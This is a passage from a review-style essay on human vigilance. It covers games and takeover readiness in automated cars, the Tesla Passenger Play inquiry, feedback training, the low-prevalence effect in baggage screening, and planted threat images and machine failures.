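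*Playing Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Scatturin and Rukzio, 2019) uses a game to study when people would accept a car overruling its driver, rather than how to keep drivers ready. Players watch another driver on a screen, along with the speed, the weather and whether the driver is attentive, distracted or tired, and press a button when they think the car should take over. The driver is imaginary because most people overrate their own driving. Everyone agreed that tailgating was dangerous. Judging someone else's mistakes might also train people to spot when an automated car needs help, but the experiment did not test this.

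Jiang, Wang and Tang of Nanjing University first surveyed four types of game and found that some helped players' awareness of the driving situation. They then ran a comparison that the other experiments lack, using a simulated Level 3 car. One group of drivers played a game with this benefit, which the researchers call a situational game, another played a game without it, and a third monitored the road. The car first prompted drivers to pay attention to the road, and 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds later prompted them to take over.

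Both groups of players took over faster than the people who only monitored, which the researchers attribute to greater alertness. Players of the situational game were also more aware of the situation than the other players, took over better, and needed less time to look at the road before taking over.

This is the best evidence so far that a game can help with an actual takeover, and that the choice of game matters. But the situational game's advantage in awareness and takeover quality was over the other game, so the result doesn't show that players know more about the traffic than drivers who have been watching it. A driver choosing between the two games should pick the situational one, but there is less evidence for playing it instead of watching the road.

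The result also seems to conflict with the Stanford result, where people who were supervising took control sooner than people who were reading or watching a film. The difference in activities may explain this, because game players have to respond often and are already acting when the request comes, while film viewers only have to watch. The Stanford students also had to deal with a tablet, and Jiang and colleagues gave their drivers at least four seconds to look up before the request.

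The Cincinnati students, who responded no faster after playing trivia, had stopped playing two minutes before the emergency. Perhaps games keep people alert only while they are playing. The texting result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because those drivers responded faster to an emergency that came after they had finished texting. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same game and varying how long before the emergency it stops.

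### Why the level of automation matters

In a Level 3 car, the driver is allowed to play, so the safety of a game depends on the few seconds after the car asks the driver to take over. The car can make those seconds easier by pausing the game, showing the takeover message on the same screen, and asking the driver to look up some time before handing over, as Jiang and colleagues did. Miller and colleagues tried the last two measures, showing some participants the message on the tablet as well as the instrument panel and giving some an extra warning 20 seconds ahead. Neither significantly changed how well participants avoided the hazard, but that may be another sign that the five-second handover was easy for everyone.

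Even a game that passes this test would be unsafe under partial automation. A Level 2 car can fail to detect that it has reached its limits, so it may hand over without a request. The driver then has to spot the problem, and a driver looking at a game won't. Supervising also made most of the Stanford students drowsy, so the drivers who most need stimulation are the ones for whom looking away is most dangerous. The only candidates for them are games that keep their eyes on the road, such as *Spot'Em*, and perhaps spoken games. Neither kind has yet made people better at stepping in.

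Tesla's cars are a real example of the risk. Their driver assistance system, Autopilot, requires the driver to watch the road. At first, Tesla allowed games on the central touchscreen only when the car was parked. In December 2020, it introduced Passenger Play, which let people play certain games while the car was moving, mostly turn-based ones with little movement on the screen. The game area shrank to make room for the driving controls, and the player had to press a button to confirm that they were a passenger.

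The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry a year later, after a Model 3 owner complained. According to NHTSA's *Tesla "Passenger Play"* (2021), the inquiry covered about 580,000 cars, and the concern was that drivers could see the games from their seats. According to Fortune's *Tesla to disable controversial video game feature* (2021), Tesla agreed almost immediately to lock the games while its cars were moving.

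According to NHTSA's *Tesla Passenger Play* (2023), the data Tesla then handed over showed that people had used the feature on only a small share of trips. But on about a third of the trips when someone played while the car was moving, the front passenger seat sensor detected nobody. Someone in the back may have been playing on a few of those trips, but NHTSA took the figure as a sign that many drivers had pressed the button and played anyway.

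The layout of the cars made this worse. In the Model 3 and Model Y, which made up 86 percent of the vehicles, only the central screen shows the speed and whether Autopilot is on. A driver checking either would have had a game in view even if a passenger was playing it.

NHTSA closed the inquiry in May 2023 without seeking a recall, though it said the data had "produced significant concerns" about distraction (Reuters, *US agency closes investigation into Tesla game feature*, 2023). NHTSA and Tesla both said they knew of no crashes connected with the feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but a year of light use could easily pass without anyone tracing a crash to a game. The figures also don't show how often Autopilot was on, so some of these drivers may have been playing while driving by hand.

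The regulator concluded that many drivers will ignore a notice on a screen, so the car has to prevent them from playing. This also applies to games meant to improve readiness. Some cars offer both Level 2 and Level 3 automation and switch between them during a journey, depending on the road and traffic. A game that helps the driver at Level 3 would have to lock whenever the car drops to Level 2, and the driver would have to notice that the rules had changed.

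## Can a video game train vigilance?

Drivers could avoid the risks of playing at the wheel by playing at home, but this would help only if the vigilance they practised in the game carried over to the road. Psychologists have built games to train vigilance and have also tested ordinary action games.

### Why feedback might help after it stops

People on watch learn very little about how well they are doing. A baggage screener who misses a knife may never find out. In training, the experimenter knows where every target is and can tell trainees how they did. This feedback, called knowledge of results, is the best-supported method of vigilance training. *Intraclass and Interclass Transfer in Training for Vigilance* (Szalma, 1997) cites experiments going back to 1959 in which feedback made people faster and more accurate. In some of them, the benefit lasted after the feedback stopped.

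Feedback could help by teaching people what a faint target looks like, which they would still know after the feedback stopped. It could also help by making a dull task seem to matter, but then the benefit would probably fade on a real shift. A 1963 experiment provides some evidence for this second explanation. People's responses were less prone to slow down if they got feedback, even though it had nothing to do with their performance.

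Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate the two explanations. They analysed results from 119 students who watched a stream of two-digit numbers for half an hour and pressed a key whenever the digits were equal or differed by one. Some students saw "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" along with their response time. Others saw a happy face for a correct response and an angry one for a mistake. The remaining groups saw a neutral face, the word "Saved" or nothing.

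Only the students who saw the words and times responded significantly faster than those who got no feedback. Accuracy and reported motivation did not differ significantly between the groups. Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback works mainly by providing information. But no other group saw its response times, so it isn't surprising that this group sped up, and it was not significantly faster than the group that saw happy and angry faces. Students in all groups improved during the half hour, so the experiment can't show whether feedback prevents a decline. It also didn't test anyone after the feedback had stopped.

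Diaz and Hancock summarise an earlier review, which found that feedback on accuracy tends to make people more accurate but slower, while feedback on speed tends to make them faster but less accurate.

Practice alone may help a little. In *A Preliminary Study Examining Novel Training Paradigms For Vigilance*, people who practised became better at telling targets from non-targets during training, but afterwards there was only a trend in that direction. A fair test of feedback therefore needs a comparison group that practises without it. In *Examining Energetic and Structural Components of Knowledge of Result*, Fraulini (2017) wrote that it was still largely unknown why many forms of vigilance training work.

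### Does the benefit carry over to a different watch?

In 1967, the psychologist Wiener argued that vigilance training is mostly general, so practice at one monitoring task should help with any other. A game meant to prepare people for many jobs depends on this being true. In 1994, Becker, Warm and Dember found that it was only partly true.

One study compared two kinds of watching task. In one, everything the watcher needs is on the screen, as when deciding whether two lines are the same length. In the other, the watcher has to rely on memory, as when deciding whether a single line is longer than usual. Training with feedback on the first kind did not help people with the second, and training on the second helped only weakly with the first.

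Szalma then asked whether training would carry over to a task that looked different but needed the same kind of judgement. He divided 96 students into six groups. They trained for 24 minutes, rested for 15, then did a 32-minute test without feedback. In the test, a ring flashed about every two seconds with a short line on either side, and students had to press the space bar if the lines were not level. The lines were not level about once a minute.

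During training, three groups heard a recorded voice say "correct", "miss" or "false alarm". The other three did the same tasks but heard only "save" after each response.

| Task practised with feedback | Kind of judgement | Sensitivity in the later test, compared with students who practised the test task without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The test task itself | Comparison on the screen | Higher |
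| A disk with a dot on each side, one sometimes further away | Comparison on the screen | Higher, by a similar amount |
| A disk with one dot, sometimes further away than usual | Comparison with memory | No significant difference |

The two disk tasks looked much more like each other than like the test, yet only one of them helped. So a training game may not have to look like the job, as long as it requires the same kind of judgement. But the memory group scored somewhat better than the untrained students, and groups of 16 could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

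This makes it less plausible that one game could suit every job. A screener looking for a gun has to compare shapes with ones they remember. A driver can notice the car drifting by comparing its position with the lane markings, but has to rely on memory to notice that it is braking later than usual.

Feedback also did not stop performance from declining. Sensitivity fell over the 32 minutes in every group, and the trained students kept about the same advantage throughout.

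Students who trained on either of the on-screen comparisons also became more cautious about reporting a target, and they stayed more cautious in the test. To see why this matters, it helps to look at the measure of sensitivity, called d′:

d′ = z(share of targets caught) − z(share of non-targets wrongly reported)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who catches 90 percent of targets and wrongly reports 4 percent of non-targets has a d′ of about 3, which is close to the average during training on two of the three tasks. If this person became more cautious about reporting targets, they might catch only 80 percent of them and wrongly report 1.4 percent of non-targets. Their d′ would still be about 3, but they would miss twice as many targets. Training that increases both sensitivity and caution may therefore not help people catch more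 targets.

The extra caution may come from how rare the targets were. There were about 27 non-targets for every target, so someone who caught 90 percent of targets and responded to 4 percent of non-targets would hear "false alarm" slightly more often than "correct". In earlier experiments, feedback on false alarms alone made people more cautious, while feedback on catches or misses alone made them readier to respond. A designer who worries most about missed targets could therefore give feedback only on catches or only on misses.

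### A game about looking for bombs

Szalma later worked with a group that built a vigilance game for the US Army. The player sees a landscape through the eyes of a soldier on foot and moves along a fixed route at a steady pace. Now and then a possible sign of a roadside bomb appears, such as a fuel can, a pressure plate or a length of wire. In training, players learn after each response whether they were right, and also when they have missed something.

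Games normally hold people's attention with frequent events and rewards, but a vigilance task is supposed to be monotonous, so the designers had to make the game dull. In 2014, the group reported that the new task was stressful in the same way as older vigilance tasks, but that performance declined only under some settings.

In *The Effect Of Knowledge Of Results For Training Vigilance*, Teo, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) found that players who received feedback did better both in training and in a later test without it. Szalma, Daly and colleagues (2018) reported four experiments with students and soldiers in *Training For Vigilance On The Move*. Feedback "systematically improved performance" in both populations, compared with training without feedback. The soldiers' results are useful confirmation because students taking part for course credit may have little reason to care about finding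 bombs.

The later phase is called a transfer test, but it was another, similar patrol in the same game with the feedback switched off. The experiments therefore show that some of what people learn from feedback lasts into the next round of the game, but not that a soldier would find more bombs on a real road or that the same player would monitor a control panel better.

In one version of the game, performance did not decline in either training or the test, even though players became less engaged and more distressed. Players who had received feedback found more targets and responded faster. This is evidence that feedback improves detection, but it can't show that feedback prevents the vigilance decrement, because no decrement occurred.

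Teo, Schmidt and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects Of Feedback In Vigilance Training*, found that feedback made little difference to the workload or stress of keeping watch. Teo, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects Of Individual Differences On Vigilance Training And Performance*, found that traits such as proneness to boredom generally did not change how well the training worked, so an employer might be able to give everyone the same training.

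A harder problem is that real targets are rare. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review written with guards at nuclear sites in mind, says sentries may stand six-hour watches for weeks without seeing anything important. At one target a minute, the rate in Szalma's earlier experiment, they would see 360 in each watch. A game needs frequent targets to give much feedback, but this also teaches people to expect targets often.

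We can estimate how much this matters using predictive power, which *Training for vigilance* introduced into this research. Positive predictive power is the share of a person's reports that are correct. For someone with a 90 percent hit rate and a 4 percent false-alarm rate, it would be about 46 percent in Szalma's earlier experiment. If we assume that only one event in 10,000 is a target, about one report in 450 would be correct. Few employers would tolerate that many false alarms, so people would have to become much more reluctant to report a target than they were in training. Although a game can teach them what to look for, it may not teach them how readily to report it.

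### Do ordinary action games help?

People who play action games tend to do better on vigilance tasks. Schmidt, Teo and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect Of Video Game Play On Performance In A Vigilance Task*, found this whether or not people had been trained with feedback. This doesn't show that games train vigilance, because people who are already good at paying attention may enjoy fast games more. *Individual Differences in Vigilance Task Performance* (2025), a conference paper, covers sport as well as video games. The same problem applies to sport, since athletes may differ from other people in many ways besides their training.

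Video game players don't seem to resist the decline in vigilance any better than non-players. In *Cognitive fatigue*, a doctoral thesis from Edith Cowan University in Australia, Brooks (2015) compared the two groups on an hour-long attention task, and both got worse by similar amounts. In a second comparison, people drove a simulator for two hours, and both groups committed more traffic violations as they tired. But players committed fewer violations while they were fresh, and they were better at handling several tasks at once.

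To find out whether games cause any of these differences, researchers have to assign people to play. In *Enhancing perceptual and attentional skills requires common demands*, Oei and Patterson (2015) assigned 55 students in Singapore who rarely played games to play one of four shooting games. Each student played on a phone or music player for an hour a day, five days a week, for a total of 20 hours. They took the same attention tests before they started and at least a day after they finished.

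One test used the attentional blink, a brief period when people who have just noticed one thing often miss the next. Students watched letters flash by and had to spot a white letter and then an X that might follow it. The X was hardest to see when it came 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after the white letter. In another test, they had to say whether any of eight rectangles had changed direction.

| Game | What the player has to do | Spotting the X | Noticing a change among eight rectangles |
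|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Combat | Deal with several enemies who shoot as soon as they appear | Better at all four delays | Better |
| Metal Gear Solid Touch | Shoot enemies who appear one at a time and wait about five seconds before firing | Better at three of the four delays | No improvement |
| Super Sniper | Search for enemies with little time pressure | Better only at the longest delay | Worse |
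| Deer Hunter | Aim at one animal at a time | No improvement | No improvement |

The fastest and most crowded game helped the most. None of the games gave a particular advantage in searching among squares or hearing a beep in noise. Oei and Patterson argue that skills transfer only when a game and a test make the same demands. Some of the details may be due to chance, because each group had about 14 students and there were many comparisons, but the overall pattern fits their explanation well. It also fits Szalma's finding that training carried over best between tasks that required the same kind of judgement.

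None of these tests was a long watch, since the whole set took about an hour. In the hearing test, two-thirds of the trials contained the beep, so the signal was not rare. If the common-demands theory is right, we should not expect Modern Combat to help much with monitoring a quiet motorway, because a player under constant fire gets no practice at waiting. A game that gave this practice would have long stretches in which nothing happened, and few people would choose to play it for 20 hours.

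Brooks's test was closer to a real watch. Non-players from the first comparison spent ten hours over four weeks learning an action game by one of two training methods. They then repeated the hour-long attention task and a set of simulated cockpit tasks, and came back three months later. They showed less fatigue after training than before, and the method made no difference.

But both groups played the game, so there was no group that only took the tests, which would have shown how much people improve through repetition. Their multitasking was still improving at the three-month follow-up, which suggests that at least some of the improvement came from practice at the test. Brooks concludes that the trained non-players remained just as susceptible to fatigue as other non-players. The experiment is weak evidence that action games help people through a long watch, but it is worth repeating with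 a proper comparison group.

Al-Shargie and colleagues review several studies that linked gaming or game training to better attention, but they doubt that games are a practical way to improve vigilance because games may distract people from their work. This is a good reason not to play during a watch, but it doesn't apply to playing beforehand.

### Is the decline a limit that nobody can train away?

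Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *Designing for human attention* that perfect sustained attention is impossible. They note that attention fluctuates several times a second, and that even elite soldiers with intensive training can't stay highly vigilant indefinitely. Experienced meditators control their attention better than most people but still have lapses. Sharpe and Tyndall write that the limit "transcends expertise and motivation", and that employers should plan for lapses by giving people breaks and leaving routine monitoring to machines.

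Szalma's 1997 experiment supports them in one respect, because feedback made students better at watching but did not slow the decline in their performance. Brooks's comparison of players and non-players gives similar support, as does the experience of Mackworth's highly motivated radar operators.

But motivation does matter. Sharpe and Tyndall themselves cite an experiment in which tired people regained their early accuracy after learning that the time they had left depended on how well they did. This suggests that they hadn't reached a fixed biological limit. People who expect to finish soon may be able to make an effort they couldn't keep up for a whole shift, though, so the result doesn't show that an employer could prevent the decline with bonuses.

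The decline is also less universal than Sharpe and Tyndall suggest. It did not appear in one version of the bomb-finding game, and Diaz and Hancock's students improved over half an hour. In some earlier experiments, feedback on catches or false alarms removed the decline while the feedback lasted. Evidently, whether performance falls depends a good deal on the task.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether training helps people detect more targets with whether it stops their attention from fading. Training can improve detection even if attention still fades. A screener who starts a shift with a higher detection rate and declines at the usual pace will still catch more weapons than before training. The case for breaks remains just as strong, because that screener will still perform worse at the end of a long watch than at the beginning.

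### Would it help on a real job?

Attention training has a mixed record outside the laboratory. An earlier study suggested that practice at tracking several moving objects on a screen helped soccer players on the field. A follow-up by Romeas, Goujat and colleagues (2025), *No transfer of 3D-Multiple Object Tracking training on game performance in soccer*, found no such benefit. Soccer is very different from a long watch, but the result is a reason not to assume that better scores on an attention game mean better performance at work.

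The military evidence is also weaker than the popularity of such games might suggest. *A review of the effectiveness of game based training for dismounted soldiers* found the evidence for training foot soldiers with computer games "not compelling". The studies were too flawed to rule out the possibility that some of the training did harm.

None of these experiments shows that a game improves detection on a real job weeks later. Szalma's students took their test 15 minutes after training. Oei and Patterson's took theirs at least a day after training, but never had to keep watch for long. Brooks followed people for three months, but on laboratory tasks they had already done several times. For now, an employer could reasonably use a game with feedback to teach new staff what targets look like, but would have no good reason to give them longer shifts or fewer breaks.

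## Do planted events in live work keep people alert?

Training before a shift can teach people what a target looks like, but it doesn't make targets any less rare during the shift, and rarity itself makes people miss them. Planted events should counter this by giving people more to find. Airports have planted fake weapons for years, so most of the evidence comes from baggage screening. The same reasoning should apply to someone waiting for an automated system to fail, though fake failures may make people distrust a machine that works.

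### Why people miss rare targets

When targets become less prevalent, meaning that a smaller share of cases contain one, people miss a larger proportion of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, drew attention to it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People's miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

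Professionals also show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. Drivers are also less likely to notice a road hazard when hazards become rare.

According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who expect few targets look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also need more evidence before they report a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare than when about half the images contained one. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether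 a target was present, did not reliably change. It is clear that people become stricter when targets are rare, but the average may be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

Someone searching for rare weapons can therefore still tell a gun from a hairdryer. They have become less willing to report one.

### A worked example

Screeners can be right to be strict about rare targets. Most things that look a little like guns are something else, and the proportion rises as guns become rarer. Signal detection theory, which supplies the sensitivity measure d′, lets us calculate how strict an ideal screener would be.

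Suppose each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence for a weapon. Among harmless bags, the evidence follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among bags with weapons, the spread is the same but the mean is 3, so d′ is 3. The screener reports a weapon whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion *c*. If a miss costs as much as a false alarm, and a proportion *p* of bags contain weapons, the best criterion is

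*c* = d′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / d′

The screener then catches a share Φ(d′ − *c*) of the weapons and wrongly reports a share Φ(−*c*) of the harmless bags, where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

| | Weapons in 1 bag in 1,000 | Weapons in 1 bag in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds against a weapon, (1 − *p*)/*p* | 999 | 49 |
| Best criterion, *c* | 3.80 | 2.80 |
| Weapons caught | 21% | 58% |
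| Harmless bags wrongly reported | 0.007% | 0.26% |

The ideal screener has the same eyesight and attention in both columns. This screener never gets bored, but still misses almost four weapons in five when 1 bag in 1,000 contains one, because weapons are so rare.

Suppose an airport has real weapons in 1 bag in 1,000 and plants enough fakes that 1 bag in 50 contains a real or fake weapon. Out of a million real bags, 1,000 contain real weapons. Planting the fakes raises the number of these the screener catches from 211 to 580. It also raises the number of false alarms from about 70 to about 2,570, which is roughly seven extra false alarms for each extra weapon caught.

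If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the screener's original criterion was the best one, and planting fakes does more harm than good because the total number of errors more than triples. Planting fakes makes sense only because a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary bag search. In this example, the fakes have the same effect as telling the screener that a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm (999/49 ≈ 20).

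The gain also requires that the screener cannot tell the fakes from real weapons. If the screener can tell them apart, finding common fakes and finding rare real weapons are separate tasks. The best criterion for finding real weapons is then still 3.80, and the screener still catches only 21 percent of them.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that both distributions have the same spread. Buser (2023) argues in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that this assumption fits X-ray searches poorly, because the evidence varies more among bags with weapons than among harmless ones. She recommends a measure called d_a, which typically treats the spread for harmless bags as 0.6 times the spread for bags with weapons. If we repeat the calculation with that ratio and a d_a of 3, the same change in prevalence raises detection from about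 56 to 74 percent. This gain is still worthwhile, but only half as large as the one calculated with equal spreads.

### Bursts of frequent targets

In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe's team tried several ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven remedies made people better at finding rare targets. In that one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback were inserted between longer stretches of rare targets without feedback. This also increased false alarms, as expected from the worked example.

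In a later experiment, the team showed newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-ray images. Weapons were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, although weapons were rare again. Extra practice might explain some of the improvement on the fifth set.

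Giving feedback only during the bursts seems to be important. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift towards a stricter criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people received feedback after every image than when they received none (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). People who are repeatedly told that they were right to judge an image empty soon learn how rare targets are. Feedback during a burst confirms that targets are common, and people apparently keep expecting them afterwards.

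Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting road hazards in which people missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they got feedback. Drivers get little explicit feedback on what they fail to notice, so laboratory results may exaggerate how much rarity affects them. Drivers may therefore need a different remedy from students in a laboratory.

False feedback can also make people more willing to report a target. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers falsely told people they had missed targets in empty images, and this helped them detect real ones. In a breast-screening task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people report too many targets. This method doesn't require a library of fake targets, but it involves lying to people about their performance, which raises problems of consent.

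### Scattering the fakes through the work

A long burst takes someone away from the real job. Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the planted targets through the work would do as well as a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the ordinary displays contained a T, and students received no feedback on them. Some students also had a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Others had 50 extra displays, all with a T, scattered among the ordinary ones. After each extra display that contained a T, a red circle showed where it was.

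Students found more of the real targets with either kind of help, and scattering worked about as well as the burst. Scattering also lets an employer track how well someone is doing throughout a shift and offer a break when performance drops.

The second experiment showed that planted targets helped people find only real targets of the same kind. Its 160 students had to look for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding real Ts but not real Os, and vice versa. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Wolfe's team, putting a water bottle in 44 percent of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1 percent of them.

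Becker and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 32 students. Four in five of the planted targets were the same letter, and the students tended to look first at shapes resembling it. With planted targets, they never looked at the target in 12.5 percent of the displays that contained one, compared with 17.8 percent without planted targets. They did not search more items before giving up.

Planted targets therefore seem to help partly by directing attention to certain shapes. This could be a problem for airports, since real bombs come in many forms. A screener who has seen hundreds of fake pistols may search efficiently for pistols but overlook something else. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general, but they could not test this with letters.

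Their fourth experiment showed that the benefit doesn't depend entirely on feedback. Students found more of the most common letter even when nothing distinguished the planted targets from the real ones. The less common letter seemed to benefit only when students received feedback. Without feedback, they missed about 30 percent of the planted targets, so they couldn't learn from those that targets were common.

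False alarms did not increase in any of these experiments, and Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that planted targets made people more sensitive rather than less strict. This is not strong evidence on its own, because in the worked example detection nearly triples while false alarms rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. Each student in the first experiment saw 225 real displays without a target, so an increase of that size would have meant about half an extra false alarm per person. The eye movements are better evidence that something besides the criterion changed.

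In breast screening, having a second person check every image may work at least as well as planting known targets. Cancer is very rare among the women screened, and some programmes do this. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did not improve sensitivity over this kind of double screening. Becker and colleagues note, however, that a second reader could be prohibitively expensive.

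### How threat image projection works

The idea of planting targets is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the British psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Threat image projection applies it to baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how the usual version works:

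1. The software selects a small share of the bags passing through the X-ray machine, usually between 1 and 4 percent.
2. It takes a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb from a library and merges it with the image of the passenger's bag.
3. The screener inspects the combined image and presses a button if it seems to contain something prohibited.
4. A message immediately shows whether there was a fake.
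5. If there was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If there wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
6. The software records whether the screener caught the fake.

At the European airport they studied, the software used two libraries of about 1,000 images each. At least 600 images in each library showed bombs, and every object appeared from four angles. The screeners knew the system was testing them, but not which bags it would use.

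The fakes make weapons appear more often, give screeners feedback that real work hardly ever provides, and measure how well each person is doing. EU rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few. Some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores. These uses can conflict, because an airport that wants high scores has a reason to keep its fakes easy, but screeners need difficult ones to learn from.

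### Can screeners recognise the fakes?

The software adds a fake threat to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the fake may not fit with the bag's contents. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 combined images from their own airport. In 17 percent of the images, the fake seemed to be in an impossible place, such as passing through the heel of a shoe. In 15 percent, it seemed to lie at an odd angle to everything else. Overall, 24 percent of the images had at least one of these faults, and some had both.

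In addition, 26 percent of the images showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Altogether, 34 percent of the images had a visual fault, an unlikely scenario or both. The proportion was 65 percent for fakes that the software had put among loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those it had put in a bag.

The raters were looking for faults and had two sessions of several hours to find them. People on shift may not notice these faults. Before the raters considered each type of fault, they judged whether the images looked artificial in general, and only 14 percent did.

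In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether the faults made the fakes easier to find. They had 83 other screeners search the same images as they would at work. Fakes at odd angles were easier to find, perhaps because they stood out from objects around them that pointed another way. Seeming to pass through other objects did not make fakes easier to find. The researchers estimated that removing the odd angles would lower the airport's detection rate only from 88 to 87 percent.

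This suggests that screeners mostly find fakes by looking for weapons, which is good news for the method. But a convincing fake can still be too easy to find. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, detection fell by about ten points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener used to finding fake bombs in nearly empty trays may expect real ones to be easier to see than they are.

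Putting more fakes into cluttered bags would help with both problems. Among images of at least medium complexity, only 6 percent had placement or alignment faults. Another solution is to prepare pictures of whole bags with real weapons inside, which lets staff throw out unconvincing ones in advance. This works only if the screener can't see the passengers' actual bags, so it suits a remote screening room better than a checkpoint.

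### What happens over a session

If planted targets keep people alert, we might expect screeners to resist the decline that Mackworth found in his radar experiments, and they seem to do so fairly well. Buser describes a laboratory experiment in which screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour, some without stopping and others with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection held up for the full hour in both groups, but people's response tendency shifted over time, and longer sessions may have caused more distress.

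She also reports a four-month field study at a European airport, where screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint for up to 60 minutes. The share of fakes they caught fell over a session only when they inspected many images per minute. They worked more efficiently as the session went on, and those who chose longer sessions did not report more distress. Results varied a good deal between screeners.

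EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, and Buser suggests that airports could consider 30 to 40. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) report that US screeners were already working for 30 minutes at a time in 2015, but they could not find out where that limit came from. Performance fell over time in some earlier studies of US screeners and rose or stayed the same in others.

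But we can't credit the fakes with this. The field study also used them to measure performance, so it had no group working without them. Screening also differs from watching a radar display or Mackworth's clock. As Speed and colleagues point out, the bag stays on the screen until the screener decides, and the screener can stop or reverse the belt. A screener who daydreams for two seconds can look again. Mackworth's watchers couldn't look back at a pointer movement they had missed, and a driver is in much the same position.

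### Do fakes help people find real weapons?

There is very little direct evidence on this. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole's team, which found that threat detection increased at airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt new technology may also have better training or newer machines. Performance data from US airports are secret, so outsiders can't easily check.

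The largest study is by Buser and colleagues, who analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared each screener's score on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited objects past screeners. Screeners found the object in 79 percent of the tests. Those who caught more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 46 percent higher odds of passing a test, which for an average screener would mean passing about 85 percent of tests instead of 79 percent.

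This shows that screeners' performance on fakes is relevant to their performance on real weapons. It doesn't show that seeing fakes makes anyone better at finding real weapons, because every screener saw fakes and there was no one to compare them with.

Screeners caught a higher share of the fakes than of the real objects, so a score of 90 percent on the fakes doesn't mean a screener would catch 90 percent of real weapons. Average scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same fakes before. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, so screeners had plenty of time to learn the rest.

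As scores approached the maximum, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. In the final six months, an airport would have needed to show each screener 324 fakes to reach the reliability that psychologists recommend for decisions about individuals. About 82 percent of the screeners had seen fewer. If an airport had sent one of them for extra training because of a slightly low score, that decision would have been based partly on luck.

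Buser and colleagues think airports still need covert tests, partly because the feedback can create false confidence. If a screener reports a suspicious object and the message shows that it wasn't a fake, the chance of a real weapon in the worked example is about 18 percent (580 out of 3,150 reports). But real bombs are far rarer than 1 bag in 1,000. A screener may see such messages for years without finding a bomb, and come to treat "no fake" as "no threat". Occasionally putting a real object in a bag is a useful reminder that a bag with no fake can still contain a threat.

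### Planting failures in a machine

Planting events is harder when someone supervises automation, because the rare event they are watching for is a failure of the machine itself, and a planted failure could make them doubt the machine. A fake gun gives a baggage screener no reason to doubt the X-ray machine.

Bainbridge noted that people often suggested raising the signal rate to keep operators attentive, but she ruled out artificial computer failures because operators would stop trusting the computer. Such distrust can worsen performance. In a study by Ephrath that she cites, performance was worse with a computer's help than without it, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

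Her objection is hard to separate from the benefit, because planted failures would make people watch more closely by leading them to expect the machine to fail. In the worked example, someone who expects a failure in 1 case in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000 catches more real failures, but also intervenes about 36 times as often when nothing is wrong. A baggage screener would then open more suitcases, but a driver at 120 km/h could brake hard for no reason in front of a lorry.

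So the objection is strongest when the machine is reliable and unnecessary interventions are dangerous, and weaker when people trust the machine too much and can easily check it. A designer could reveal each fake immediately afterwards, as airport software does, so that operators could keep the fakes separate from the machine's real record. But an operator who has seen many such fakes might mistake a real failure for another fake.

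### Failures during training

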